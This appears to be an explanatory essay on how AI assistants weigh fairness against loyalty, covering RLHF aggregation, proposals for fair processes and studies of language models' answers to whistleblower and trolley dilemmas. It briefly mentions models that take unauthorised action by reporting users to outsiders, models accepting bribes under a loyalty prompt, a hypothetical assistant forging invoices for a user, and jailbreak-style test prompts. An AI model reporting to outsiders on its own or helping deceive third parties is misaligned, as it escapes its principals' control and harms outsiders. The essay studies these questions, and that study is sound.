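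But partialists have already spent their careers reflecting on loyalty, and they still think a father has a special reason to save his own child. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to lack facts or time to think. Some people also wish they were more loyal than they are. If Dana is ashamed that she once abandoned a friend in trouble, becoming more like the person she wishes she were would make her more partial.

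Armstrong also points out, in the Future of Life Institute's interview, that very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent, so people who keep revising their values to make them consistent may end up discarding much of what they cared about. Counting everyone equally is simpler than having different duties to a daughter, a colleague and a compatriot. Even if reflection did lead most people to impartiality, they might have reached it because it is simple rather than because it is right.

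The definition also slightly favours universal fairness. People who had all grown up together would presumably feel some loyalty to one another, so imagining that they had enlarges the group before anyone has reflected on whether it should be larger. The requirement that wishes converge affects loyalties to particular people most. Two parents who want the same school place for their children will still disagree after years of thought, but they might agree that parents in general may put their own children first. Reflection would probably remove loyalties based on ignorance and leave parents' love for their children largely intact. Its effect on loyalties in between, such as patriotism, is much harder to predict.

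Nobody knows how to run the calculation, so we can't check any of these guesses. *New year, new research agenda post* says that researchers couldn't yet design a satisfactory value learner even with unlimited computing power.

### Values without a utility function

Developers of AI systems have mostly asked people which of two answers they prefer, then trained the system to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) says that most widely used systems rest on the assumption that a machine which satisfies people's preferences will also respect their values. She reviews a growing body of work that rejects that assumption.

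Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values are incommensurable. Suppose Dana reports her friends' wrongdoing half the time and stays silent half the time. A machine that fits a utility function to her choices will infer that the two options are equally good to her. If they are incommensurable, the machine may still predict her behaviour fairly well, but it would be wrong to tell her that she doesn't mind which she does.

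Other researchers want machines to learn people's reasons as well as their rankings. Li describes a 2025 proposal by Edelman and colleagues, who distinguish thin values, which come with little justification, from thick ones, which include enough information to judge whether they should guide anyone. Two employees may both prefer silence to reporting, one because a friend confided in her and the other because he wants to avoid an awkward office. Their preferences and behaviour would look the same, but a thick description would show that only the first is being loyal. However, people can be mistaken about their reasons or flatter themselves, and someone still has to decide which reasons are good.

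Li also reports that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest AI systems should be more like tools built for a particular purpose and should follow norms that the people involved could agree on for that purpose. A machine that audits the firm's accounts would then flag the missing $1,000 whoever took it, while Dana's personal assistant could help her work out what to say to her friend. Neither machine would need a complete theory of how Dana weighs fairness against loyalty. This resembles the moral division of labour that Nagel wanted between institutions and private life, and it suits machines better than people because a machine, unlike a person, can have a single role.

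It works less well when one machine has two roles. If Dana's assistant also keeps the firm's ledger, it may find the theft before she does. A bookkeeper who found it would have a duty to use that information for the firm's benefit, but Dana may have assumed that her assistant was working for her. The machine can't resolve this conflict by studying Dana's preferences more closely, because the firm and its other employees also have a claim to be consulted.

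## Whose balance should a widely shared AI system follow?

Dana's colleagues are few enough to consult, but most AI assistants serve millions of people. The same training shapes the answers they all get when they ask about an embezzling friend. That training builds in some balance between fairness and loyalty, even if nobody at the company deliberately chose one.

### A vote hidden in the training

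Developers usually train an assistant on raters' choices between pairs of answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use the choices to build a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

The scores usually come from the same formula that a machine could use to interpret Dana's silence. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the fair answer, reporting a friend, and 40% prefer the loyal one, staying silent. To fit these choices, the fair answer's score has to be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An assistant that maximises the score will then tell everyone to report. The same would happen if the raters had split 51 to 49, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The formula treats disagreement between people as one person's wavering,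 so it counts the settled belief in loyalty of the 40% as noise.

In practice, developers also penalise the assistant for drifting too far from the starting model. In this example, training multiplies the starting model's odds of recommending a report by 1.5^*β*, where *β* is how strongly the training favours high scores. The table shows how often the trained assistant would recommend reporting.

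| *β* | Starting model recommends reporting 50% of the time | Starting model recommends reporting 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

The balance therefore depends on the starting model's tendencies and a technical setting as well as on the raters. Xiao and colleagues propose changing the penalty so that the assistant's answers match the raters' split. In their tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

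If a system matches the split, 60% of people who ask about the $1,000 get one answer and 40% get the other, by chance. This seems a strange way to advise anyone, but the case for it is better when a system hands out something scarce. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk based on Broome's theory of fairness, argues that systems should respect claims in proportion to their strength, and that some randomness helps them do so. A lottery gives the person with the weaker claim some chance, which she wouldn't have if the system always picked the strongest claim.

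### When there is a third answer

Now suppose raters also see a third answer, which advises pressing the friend to confess. The 60% rank reporting first, pressing second and silence last. The 40% rank pressing first, silence second and reporting last. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| | Over reporting | Over pressing | Over silence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
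| Report | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Press to confess | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Stay silent | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Pressing the friend gets the highest average score, although most raters prefer reporting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model with unlimited data and no limits on how it scores each answer ranks answers by this average. This amounts to the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking.

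Many developers first replace the raters' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the reward model then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win. Reporting wins both of its comparisons, so it now ranks first. This step determines whether the assistant tells you to talk to your friend before you go to the manager, though an engineer could see it as tidying the data.

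Language models produce many wordings of the same advice, which can also change the result. If the raters saw four versions of the advice to report and liked them equally, each version would average 54% and pressing would average 52%. Reporting would then win even on the Borda count, although nobody had changed their mind. Raters could also make reporting win by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer silence to pressing, the average for pressing would fall to 40%.

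This hidden vote favours neither fairness nor loyalty. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That works well in the $1,000 case as long as the friend might still confess. Once the friend has refused, only reporting and silence are left, and the option preferred by the 60% wins.

The vote also doesn't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% who need it and wastes time worth 1 to everyone else. Mentioning it would benefit people by 1.2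 on average but lose the vote by 80 to 20. A junior clerk suspected of someone else's theft is in the same position as these students, because few raters will ever have been in her situation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone. They suggest learning a range of scores for each answer, which at least shows where raters disagree. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a version of their method that judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Judging options this way would probably also favour pressing the friend, since nobody in the example ranks it last.

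Another remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the system to do as well as possible for the group of raters it serves worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) is meant to improve on it, but in a preliminary test where the minority made up 1% of the raters, its win rate for that minority was 34%, compared with 33% for MaxMin-RLHF. Some of the evidence for such remedies also comes from disagreements that matter much less than those over loyalty. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for example, uses 60 simulated raters who differ over whether answers should be short, detailed or technical.

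### Gabriel's fair processes

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, argued that the main task is to work out how people who disagree about morality could fairly choose principles for AI, not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He reasoned that even someone who had found that theory couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it in would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He discussed three possible ways to choose the principles.

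One approach is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate. They would rule out helping to torture a suspect, but they don't settle whether to report a friend over $1,000. He also notes that rights against harm have wide support, while rights to food or health care have less. Human rights are therefore least helpful when a rich country is deciding how much it owes to foreigners.

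The second approach is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this principle would require AI to benefit the world's poorest people first, which would leave little room for national loyalty.

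The third approach is to combine people's views, either by continuously adding up their preferences or by having them discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel recognises that Arrow's theorem and similar results rule out a perfect method.

All three start from the idea that people are free and equal. A loyal tribe could object to this, as it could to Barry's theory, because giving everyone an equal say is already partly impartial. But an equal say in choosing principles doesn't require principles that treat everyone alike. Gabriel includes an ethic built on relationships and collective bonds among the reasonable options, so people who value loyalty could argue for it and might win.

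Gabriel has since developed the argument with Geoffrey Keeling. *A Matter of Principle* (2025) criticises two popular goals for AI: following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". It argues that neither goal gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, since what helps one may harm another. They also fail to offer a justification to everyone the system affects, including people who don't use it. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel adds that when AI becomes part of a society's major institutions, its developers owe citizens a public justification and should pay particular attention to the worst-off.

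Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles, according to their research group, MINT. They concluded that, where people reasonably disagree, none of these current methods gives us enough reason to believe a system's moral answers or makes those answers politically legitimate. Their conclusion is compatible with Gabriel's view, because a fair process can be the right goal even if nobody has achieved one.

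### Choosing behind a veil

Gabriel and his colleagues tested one of his three proposals in five online studies with 2,508 people, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees, and some positions in the group had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the most. Some knew their position when they chose, and others learned it afterwards.

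In four of the studies, people who didn't know their position were more likely to choose helping the disadvantaged, with odds 2.2 to 9.3 times those of people who knew. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect. Perhaps people respond to the word "disadvantaged" as well as to the veil, though this study had only 235 participants and could have missed a real effect.

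The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now lose by it, the figures were 29% and 33%, so the veil didn't simply make people more likely to stick with their first choice.

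This is good evidence that the veil reduces selfishness, but the experiment didn't test loyalty, because the other three players were computer bots that most participants took for strangers. The veil is neutral only between people who already agree about what it should hide. If your sister were one of the players, the researchers would have to decide whether to hide her position as well as yours. If they hid only yours, you could still choose the principle that favoured her. If they hid both, they would remove the influence of your loyalty along with that of your self-interest, and a partialist could say that they had discarded a moral reason.

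You could still choose a loyal principle behind a complete veil of ignorance, such as "Each assistant should put its own user's family first", if you thought everyone would be better off under it. An impartialist can accept this kind of loyalty. The researchers also told PsyPost (2023) that their harvesting task was very specific and that how to choose values through a fair and inclusive process remains an open question.

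### Writing principles together

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. The choice of who gives feedback may matter most for loyalty. If a company asks only its customers, other people affected by its system have no say, just as foreigners have no vote in a national election on aid. The proposal makes these decisions visible, but someone still has to make them.

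In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They kept the statements that had support across opinion groups and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles, and the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. This is consistent with the finding that most people favour their families, because people who want impartial judges also favour their own children at home. But keeping only the statements that the groups agree on leaves out those that divide them, where a conflict between fairness and loyalty would probably appear.

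Written principles also need someone to apply them. "Be fair" and "support the user's relationships" could both win a large majority but support opposite advice about your friend. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that the principles either conflict or don't favour any answer in a substantial share of rating decisions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters in such cases to judges and argues that they have too much discretion and that nobody examines it. If most raters put fairness first, the system will too, whatever principles the public wrote.

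In a 2024 experiment with 500 Americans, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to gather people's reasons instead of their votes. A chatbot asked each person how an assistant should respond to a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and tried to identify the value behind the answer. Participants then read stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements in a "moral graph", with arrows pointing to the values people considered wiser. Around 89% of participants thought the result was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

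Someone who starts with "protect your friend" may be happy to move to "help your friend put things right", because the second value keeps what she cared about. The method, which draws an arrow from the first value to the second, therefore suits conflicts that a better description of loyalty can resolve. But Klingefjord and his colleagues have no answer for conflicts in which one side must lose, such as when two parents want the same school place. The arrows also depend on who draws them. Villagers who admire sons for protecting their fathers might see a move toward loyalty as growing wiser, while auditors might think the wiser move is away from it.

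Another approach, resource-rational contractualism, holds that a system should approximate what the affected people would agree to if they had time to negotiate. The psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues have proposed it both as a theory of moral thinking and as a guide for AI. Since full negotiation is rarely possible, the system uses shortcuts. It might follow a standard rule in a familiar case and simulate the bargaining in an unusual one with high stakes.

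The starting point affects the result here, as it did when moral views bargained with each other. In a simulated negotiation between you, your friend and the employer, the employer could threaten dismissal, while the clerk would have no threat to make. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation, which would presumably stop bargaining power from deciding the result. This protects the clerk better but is less neutral between fairness and loyalty, because the deliberators have to set their loyalties aside at least while they choose the rules.

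### One standard or many

Developers could avoid some of these disputes by adapting the assistant to each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that every way of combining people's preferences favours some values over others, and that people who disagree with the majority on several points lose on all of them. Even people who usually agree with the majority can lose on some questions. If 70% of people agree with the majority on each of three unrelated questions, only about 34% agree with it on all three.

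People's preferences about AI vary. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that their preferences were subjective and depended on context. A personal assistant could learn that you want blunt advice, or that nobody in your family makes a large decision without asking an uncle.

A single standard could also reduce the variety of advice people hear. People have long taken advice about their friends from relatives, priests and newspaper columnists, who disagree with each other. If one assistant replaced many of these advisers and always told people to treat a friend as they would a stranger, the view of the 40% could disappear from that advice. Some users might come to see their own loyalty as a mistake, so a system trained to be impartial could weaken their attachments without anyone intending it. Nobody has shown that this is happening.

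Loyal systems could do more direct harm to outsiders. Hiding a theft takes skill and nerve, so most friends of embezzlers do little more than keep quiet. An assistant that produced convincing fake invoices for any loyal friend who asked would remove that limit. Assistants could also repeat Parfit's problem of the two parents on a larger scale. Suppose a clinic has 60 appointments and 50 people need one. If each person's assistant reserves three so that its user can choose later, the first 20 users take them all, leaving none for the other 30. If every assistant were limited to one reservation, everyone would get an appointment.

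An AI system should probably let people decide how much it helps them favor those they are loyal to with what is their own, but follow shared rules about what they owe to others. A user could get help spending all their savings on a brother, but not help taking a clinic's appointments or a firm's money for him. Most partialists already accept such limits. The advice could also follow local law, for example on whether a mother must testify against her son. Communities will still disagree about where the line falls, and those that think it shameful to report a brother will see a shared rule as someone else's morality.

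### Working for one person

An AI assistant's partiality toward you comes from its role, like a lawyer's toward a client, rather than from a friendship of its own that it must weigh against fairness. A lawyer argues for her client's side, but her profession's rules, set in advance, forbid her to forge evidence.

Developers have begun to write similar rules. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should follow instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users, but not from anyone else. Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that use its models, then those from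 users, and it restricts help with harming other people.

These rules let an assistant favour its user within impartial limits, much as Barry and Nagel proposed for citizens. It can help you plan a difficult conversation with your friend, but it should refuse to falsify the accounts. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also, for now, essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough. This restriction is based on the risk of error rather than on loyalty, since a system that talked to millions of people and wrongly reported one in a thousand of them would accuse thousands of innocent people.

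The rules also help with the assistant that keeps the firm's ledger and advises Dana. If the firm set it up to check the accounts, telling the firm about the missing $1,000 is part of its job. If Dana pays for it herself and asks it about her friend, it should advise her and leave any report to her. The same software can do either job, so Dana needs to know which one it is doing before she mentions her friend.

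## How do language models handle the conflict?

Developers write rules for how an assistant should behave, but those rules don't show how it will answer when somebody's friend has committed a crime. To find out, researchers have begun giving language models the kinds of dilemmas that psychologists give people.

### Three questions about one crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) adapts the whistleblower's dilemma. Each prompt described someone who witnessed an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. The mildest fraud was padding a travel claim by $20, and the worst involved $20,000 and fabricated vendor slips. The culprit was a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The prompt ended with one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it?

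With variations in wording, this produced 1,296 prompts, 432 for each question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 had to answer them with yes or no and give a reason.

Every model's median rate of "yes" across the 16 combinations of severity and closeness was above 90% when the question was whether reporting was right. The models answered "yes" only about half the time when the question was whether people report. Their answers about what they would do themselves were close to their answers about what was right. The rate of "yes" for all three questions rose with the severity of the crime and fell with the culprit's closeness to the witness, but closeness had little effect on answers about what was right.

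In one case, a person sees their best friend break into a house and steal the valuables. The model o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. It also answered that people don't report such a friend, because they are loyal and find it painful to betray someone close.

People similarly say they would protect a loved one who had committed a crime, even though they think they shouldn't. The models differ from people mainly in their third answer, which was that they would report the loved one.

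The wording of the prompts may explain part of this difference. They describe the culprit as "their best friend", meaning the witness's, but ask the model "Do you report it?" A model that takes the question literally is deciding whether to report somebody else's friend, to whom it owes no loyalty. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to this question only 82% of the time, compared with over 99% for the other two models.

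The researchers also counted moral words in the models' reasons. Loyalty words were more common in predictions about people and in answers against reporting, while fairness and authority words were more common in answers that favored reporting. But the dictionary they used counts "family" as a loyalty word, so a model could score as more loyal just by repeating that the culprit was family. A second method, which scores whole passages instead of counting words, gave similar results.

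Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions about people ranked them in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the annotators judged whether someone *should* report each case, while the models predicted whether people would. All four annotators agreed on only 61% of the cases. The paper describes them as hired in one place and as members of the research team in another, and it gives the average gap between their rates and the models' as 23 percentage points in the text and 25 in the appendix. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how accurately the models predict real behaviour.

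### How much a relationship matters

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much personal relationships affect language models' moral judgments. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone can keep or break a moral rule, such as one where the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang leader. They then changed one feature at a time, by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims the decision-maker's family or friends.

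The researchers tested 22 models on these dilemmas and 132 people on 20 of them. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the rate of rule-breaking. The figures for models come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations. "Open" models are those anyone can download.

| Change | People | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences spelled out | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
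| Suffering described vividly | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Someone close affected | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

A relationship affected people more than it affected the models. It raised people's rule-breaking by 12 points, from 57% to 69%. The two largest open models, both from DeepSeek, came close, with an average shift of 10.7 points. GPT-5.1 shifted by 4.7 points, or 3.3 when it reasoned step by step before answering.

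The difference is suggestive, but the human figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 19 points, which includes the average for closed models. The participants were mostly young Europeans, and the researchers told them to follow their first intuition. People who take longer may give loyalty less weight. The people and the models also answered mostly different dilemmas. Among the 20 they shared, the dilemmas where a relationship most changed people's answers often differed from those where it most changed a given model's answers.

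In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) measured how wrong models rate disloyalty itself, which neither of the previous two studies did. Kirgis had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Each describes a violation of one of the standards in moral foundations theory or of a social convention. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a sample of Americans surveyed for a paper published in 2015.

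The models differed most from people on loyalty. They gave lower wrongness ratings than people did to acts such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. On average, they also rated breaches of authority and sanctity as less serious than people did, and breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more serious. OpenAI's models gave breaches of loyalty especially low ratings, and for most developers, the more capable models' ratings were further from those of the American sample.

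Kirgis calls these results preliminary because they rest on a small set of questions and one sample of people. Each description also presents only one kind of wrong, so the results don't show what a model would choose if loyalty and fairness conflicted.

### How easily the balance moves

A short instruction can greatly change a model's answers. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley. They told each model to answer as an ethics expert, either with no further guidance or with one of nine outlooks to follow, including "fairness and equality" and "familial loyalty".

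In one version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading for your best friend, and you can divert it so that it kills a stranger instead. On the website that supplied the problems, 75% of about 10 million votes were for saving the friend. Only two of the 15 model versions listed saved the friend when no outlook was specified. The rate was about the same, 13%, under the fairness instruction, but it was 81% under the familial loyalty instruction.

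The exact numbers may be unreliable. Ding and colleagues describe the alternative victim as one stranger in their list of problems but as five in their results, and 81% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 14 models. The loyalty instruction also raised acceptance of a bribe from 0% to 75%, though taking a bribe has little to do with family. Perhaps the models treated the instruction as permission to be partial in general, including to themselves.

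Researchers can also change how much relationships affect a model's answers by altering its internal activity. Sauter and Schirmer recorded this activity in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it read the stranger and family versions of each dilemma, and averaged the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new dilemmas made the relationship affect its answers more, and subtracting enough of it removed or reversed the effect. This method changed the answers more than a written instruction did, and lowered the model's scores on general tests by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal AI system might need less sensitivity to relationships and a personal assistant more.

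Rewording a prompt can change how a model ranks moral statements, even when the new wording isn't meant to affect values. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 35 people and 12 models ranked the same 140 moral statements. When the researchers rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings before and after had a correlation of only 0.10 or 0.30, depending on how much randomness they allowed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. They ran each wording only three times, and this model's rankings varied a good deal even when the wording stayed the same. The models also organised the statements differently from people, with a best score of 0.18 on one measure and 0.37 on another, where 1 is a perfect match. The study is a reason to distrust any test that uses a single wording, but its statements covered morality in general, so it doesn't show that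 models are especially unstable about loyalty.

The language of the question seems to matter less, at least for favouring relatives. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models rate the acceptability of various acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages. In the second of the paper's two studies, 15 cases left the state of a country's institutions unclear. Of these, two cases that set kinship against merit had the ratings that varied least between languages, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. Ratings for betraying an organisation were among those that varied most, and the models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. But none of the 15 cases had a standard deviation above about 0.34 points.

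Powdthavee expected answers to differ more between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions. Several preregistered tests, including the main one, found no significant effect. Powdthavee suggests that views of nepotism are more stable across cultures, but the models' developers might also have trained them all to condemn it in every language.

### Where the lean might come from

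Kirgis suggests that honesty training could explain the low ratings for loyalty, because being loyal often means hiding something. An employee who jokes about his company's bad year, for example, is telling the truth, so a model trained to be honest may rate the joke as barely wrong.

Sauter and Schirmer's results give this idea weak support. Making the person affected a relative or friend raised the models' willingness to deceive by only 2.7 points, less than for any other rule with at least ten such dilemmas. But it also raised their willingness to kill by only 4.1 points, which honesty can't explain. A better test would use choices that require no concealment, such as dividing $1,000 between a friend and a stranger. If models favoured the friend as much as people do there, but less than people do when the choice required concealment, honesty training would be the likely cause of the difference.

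The raters whose choices developers use in training are another possible cause. If a modest majority of them put fairness first, training could make the model do so almost every time. A developer could check this by comparing the raters' choices in these dilemmas with the trained model's, then retraining the same starting model on choices from people who care more about loyalty. To test the effect of written principles, the developer could instead keep the same raters and add or remove a principle about respecting close relationships.

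The lean might also come from the text that models first learn from. Testing this would mean questioning a model at that stage, but such models don't follow instructions reliably. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* therefore compared only finished versions of OLMo, an open model, in two sizes and with two kinds of later training. The four versions called reporting right in 58% to 99% of cases, and in 11% to 78% of cases they predicted that a person would report. Later training and size therefore seem to matter a good deal, but without results from the starting models we can't tell in which direction the training shifted the answers.

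There may be more than one cause, since raters may be following written principles that tell them to reward honesty. To separate the causes' effects, a developer would have to change one cause at a time and keep the rest of the training the same. Outsiders can do this with open models, but they depend on the developer for closed ones.

### A defect or a standard?

A model's lean toward fairness looks like a defect if models ought to share people's values. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* warns that consistently giving loyalty little weight may be coherent but "culturally selective", since many communities, including some in East and South Asia, tie a person's duties to their relationships and roles. If someone from such a community asks for advice about her brother, the model could treat her duty to him as a temptation to resist.

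But an adviser's job is to say what someone should do, rather than predict what they will do. A doctor who expects a patient to keep smoking still tells him to stop. On this view, a model does nothing wrong by predicting that people will stay silent about a crime while recommending that they report it, and people's own doubts about shielding criminals support that recommendation.

This second view seems right about serious crimes. It is less convincing about Kirgis's results, because those models rated disloyalty as less wrong than the average American did in 2015, even when nobody had committed a crime. An adviser that underestimates the harm of a betrayal may give bad advice even if fairness should take priority. But the American average isn't a standard of what is right, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models are mistaken.

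The format of the tests also makes it hard to judge the advice. Models could only answer yes or no, so they couldn't recommend pressing the friend to confess first, which is often the best answer. Some of the models that answered "report" might have recommended this if the researchers had let them. Sauter and Schirmer list the lack of compromises and follow-up questions among the limits of their study.

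A model's stated choice can differ from its conduct, as a person's can. The models that answered "yes, I report" had nobody to report to, and their answers had no consequences. To test conduct, researchers could have a model check a firm's accounts, find the missing $1,000 and have the option of emailing the manager, and vary whether the culprit is the user's friend. The model's conduct might differ from its stated choice for good reason. For example, a model that followed Anthropic's constitution could answer that reporting is right and still not contact outsiders without authorisation.

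All the models in these studies are also older than the ones now in use. Zheng and colleagues tested some of the newest, including GPT-5.2, but the whistleblower study used models from 2025 or earlier. Kirgis found that more capable models gave loyalty less weight, and Sauter and Schirmer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models reacted less to context than their older ones. If that trend has continued, current models from these companies lean even further toward fairness. But a developer can reverse such a trend with one round of training, and a user may be able to do so with a sentence. Anyone relying on a particular model's advice about a friend should therefore test that model with several wordings of the question.
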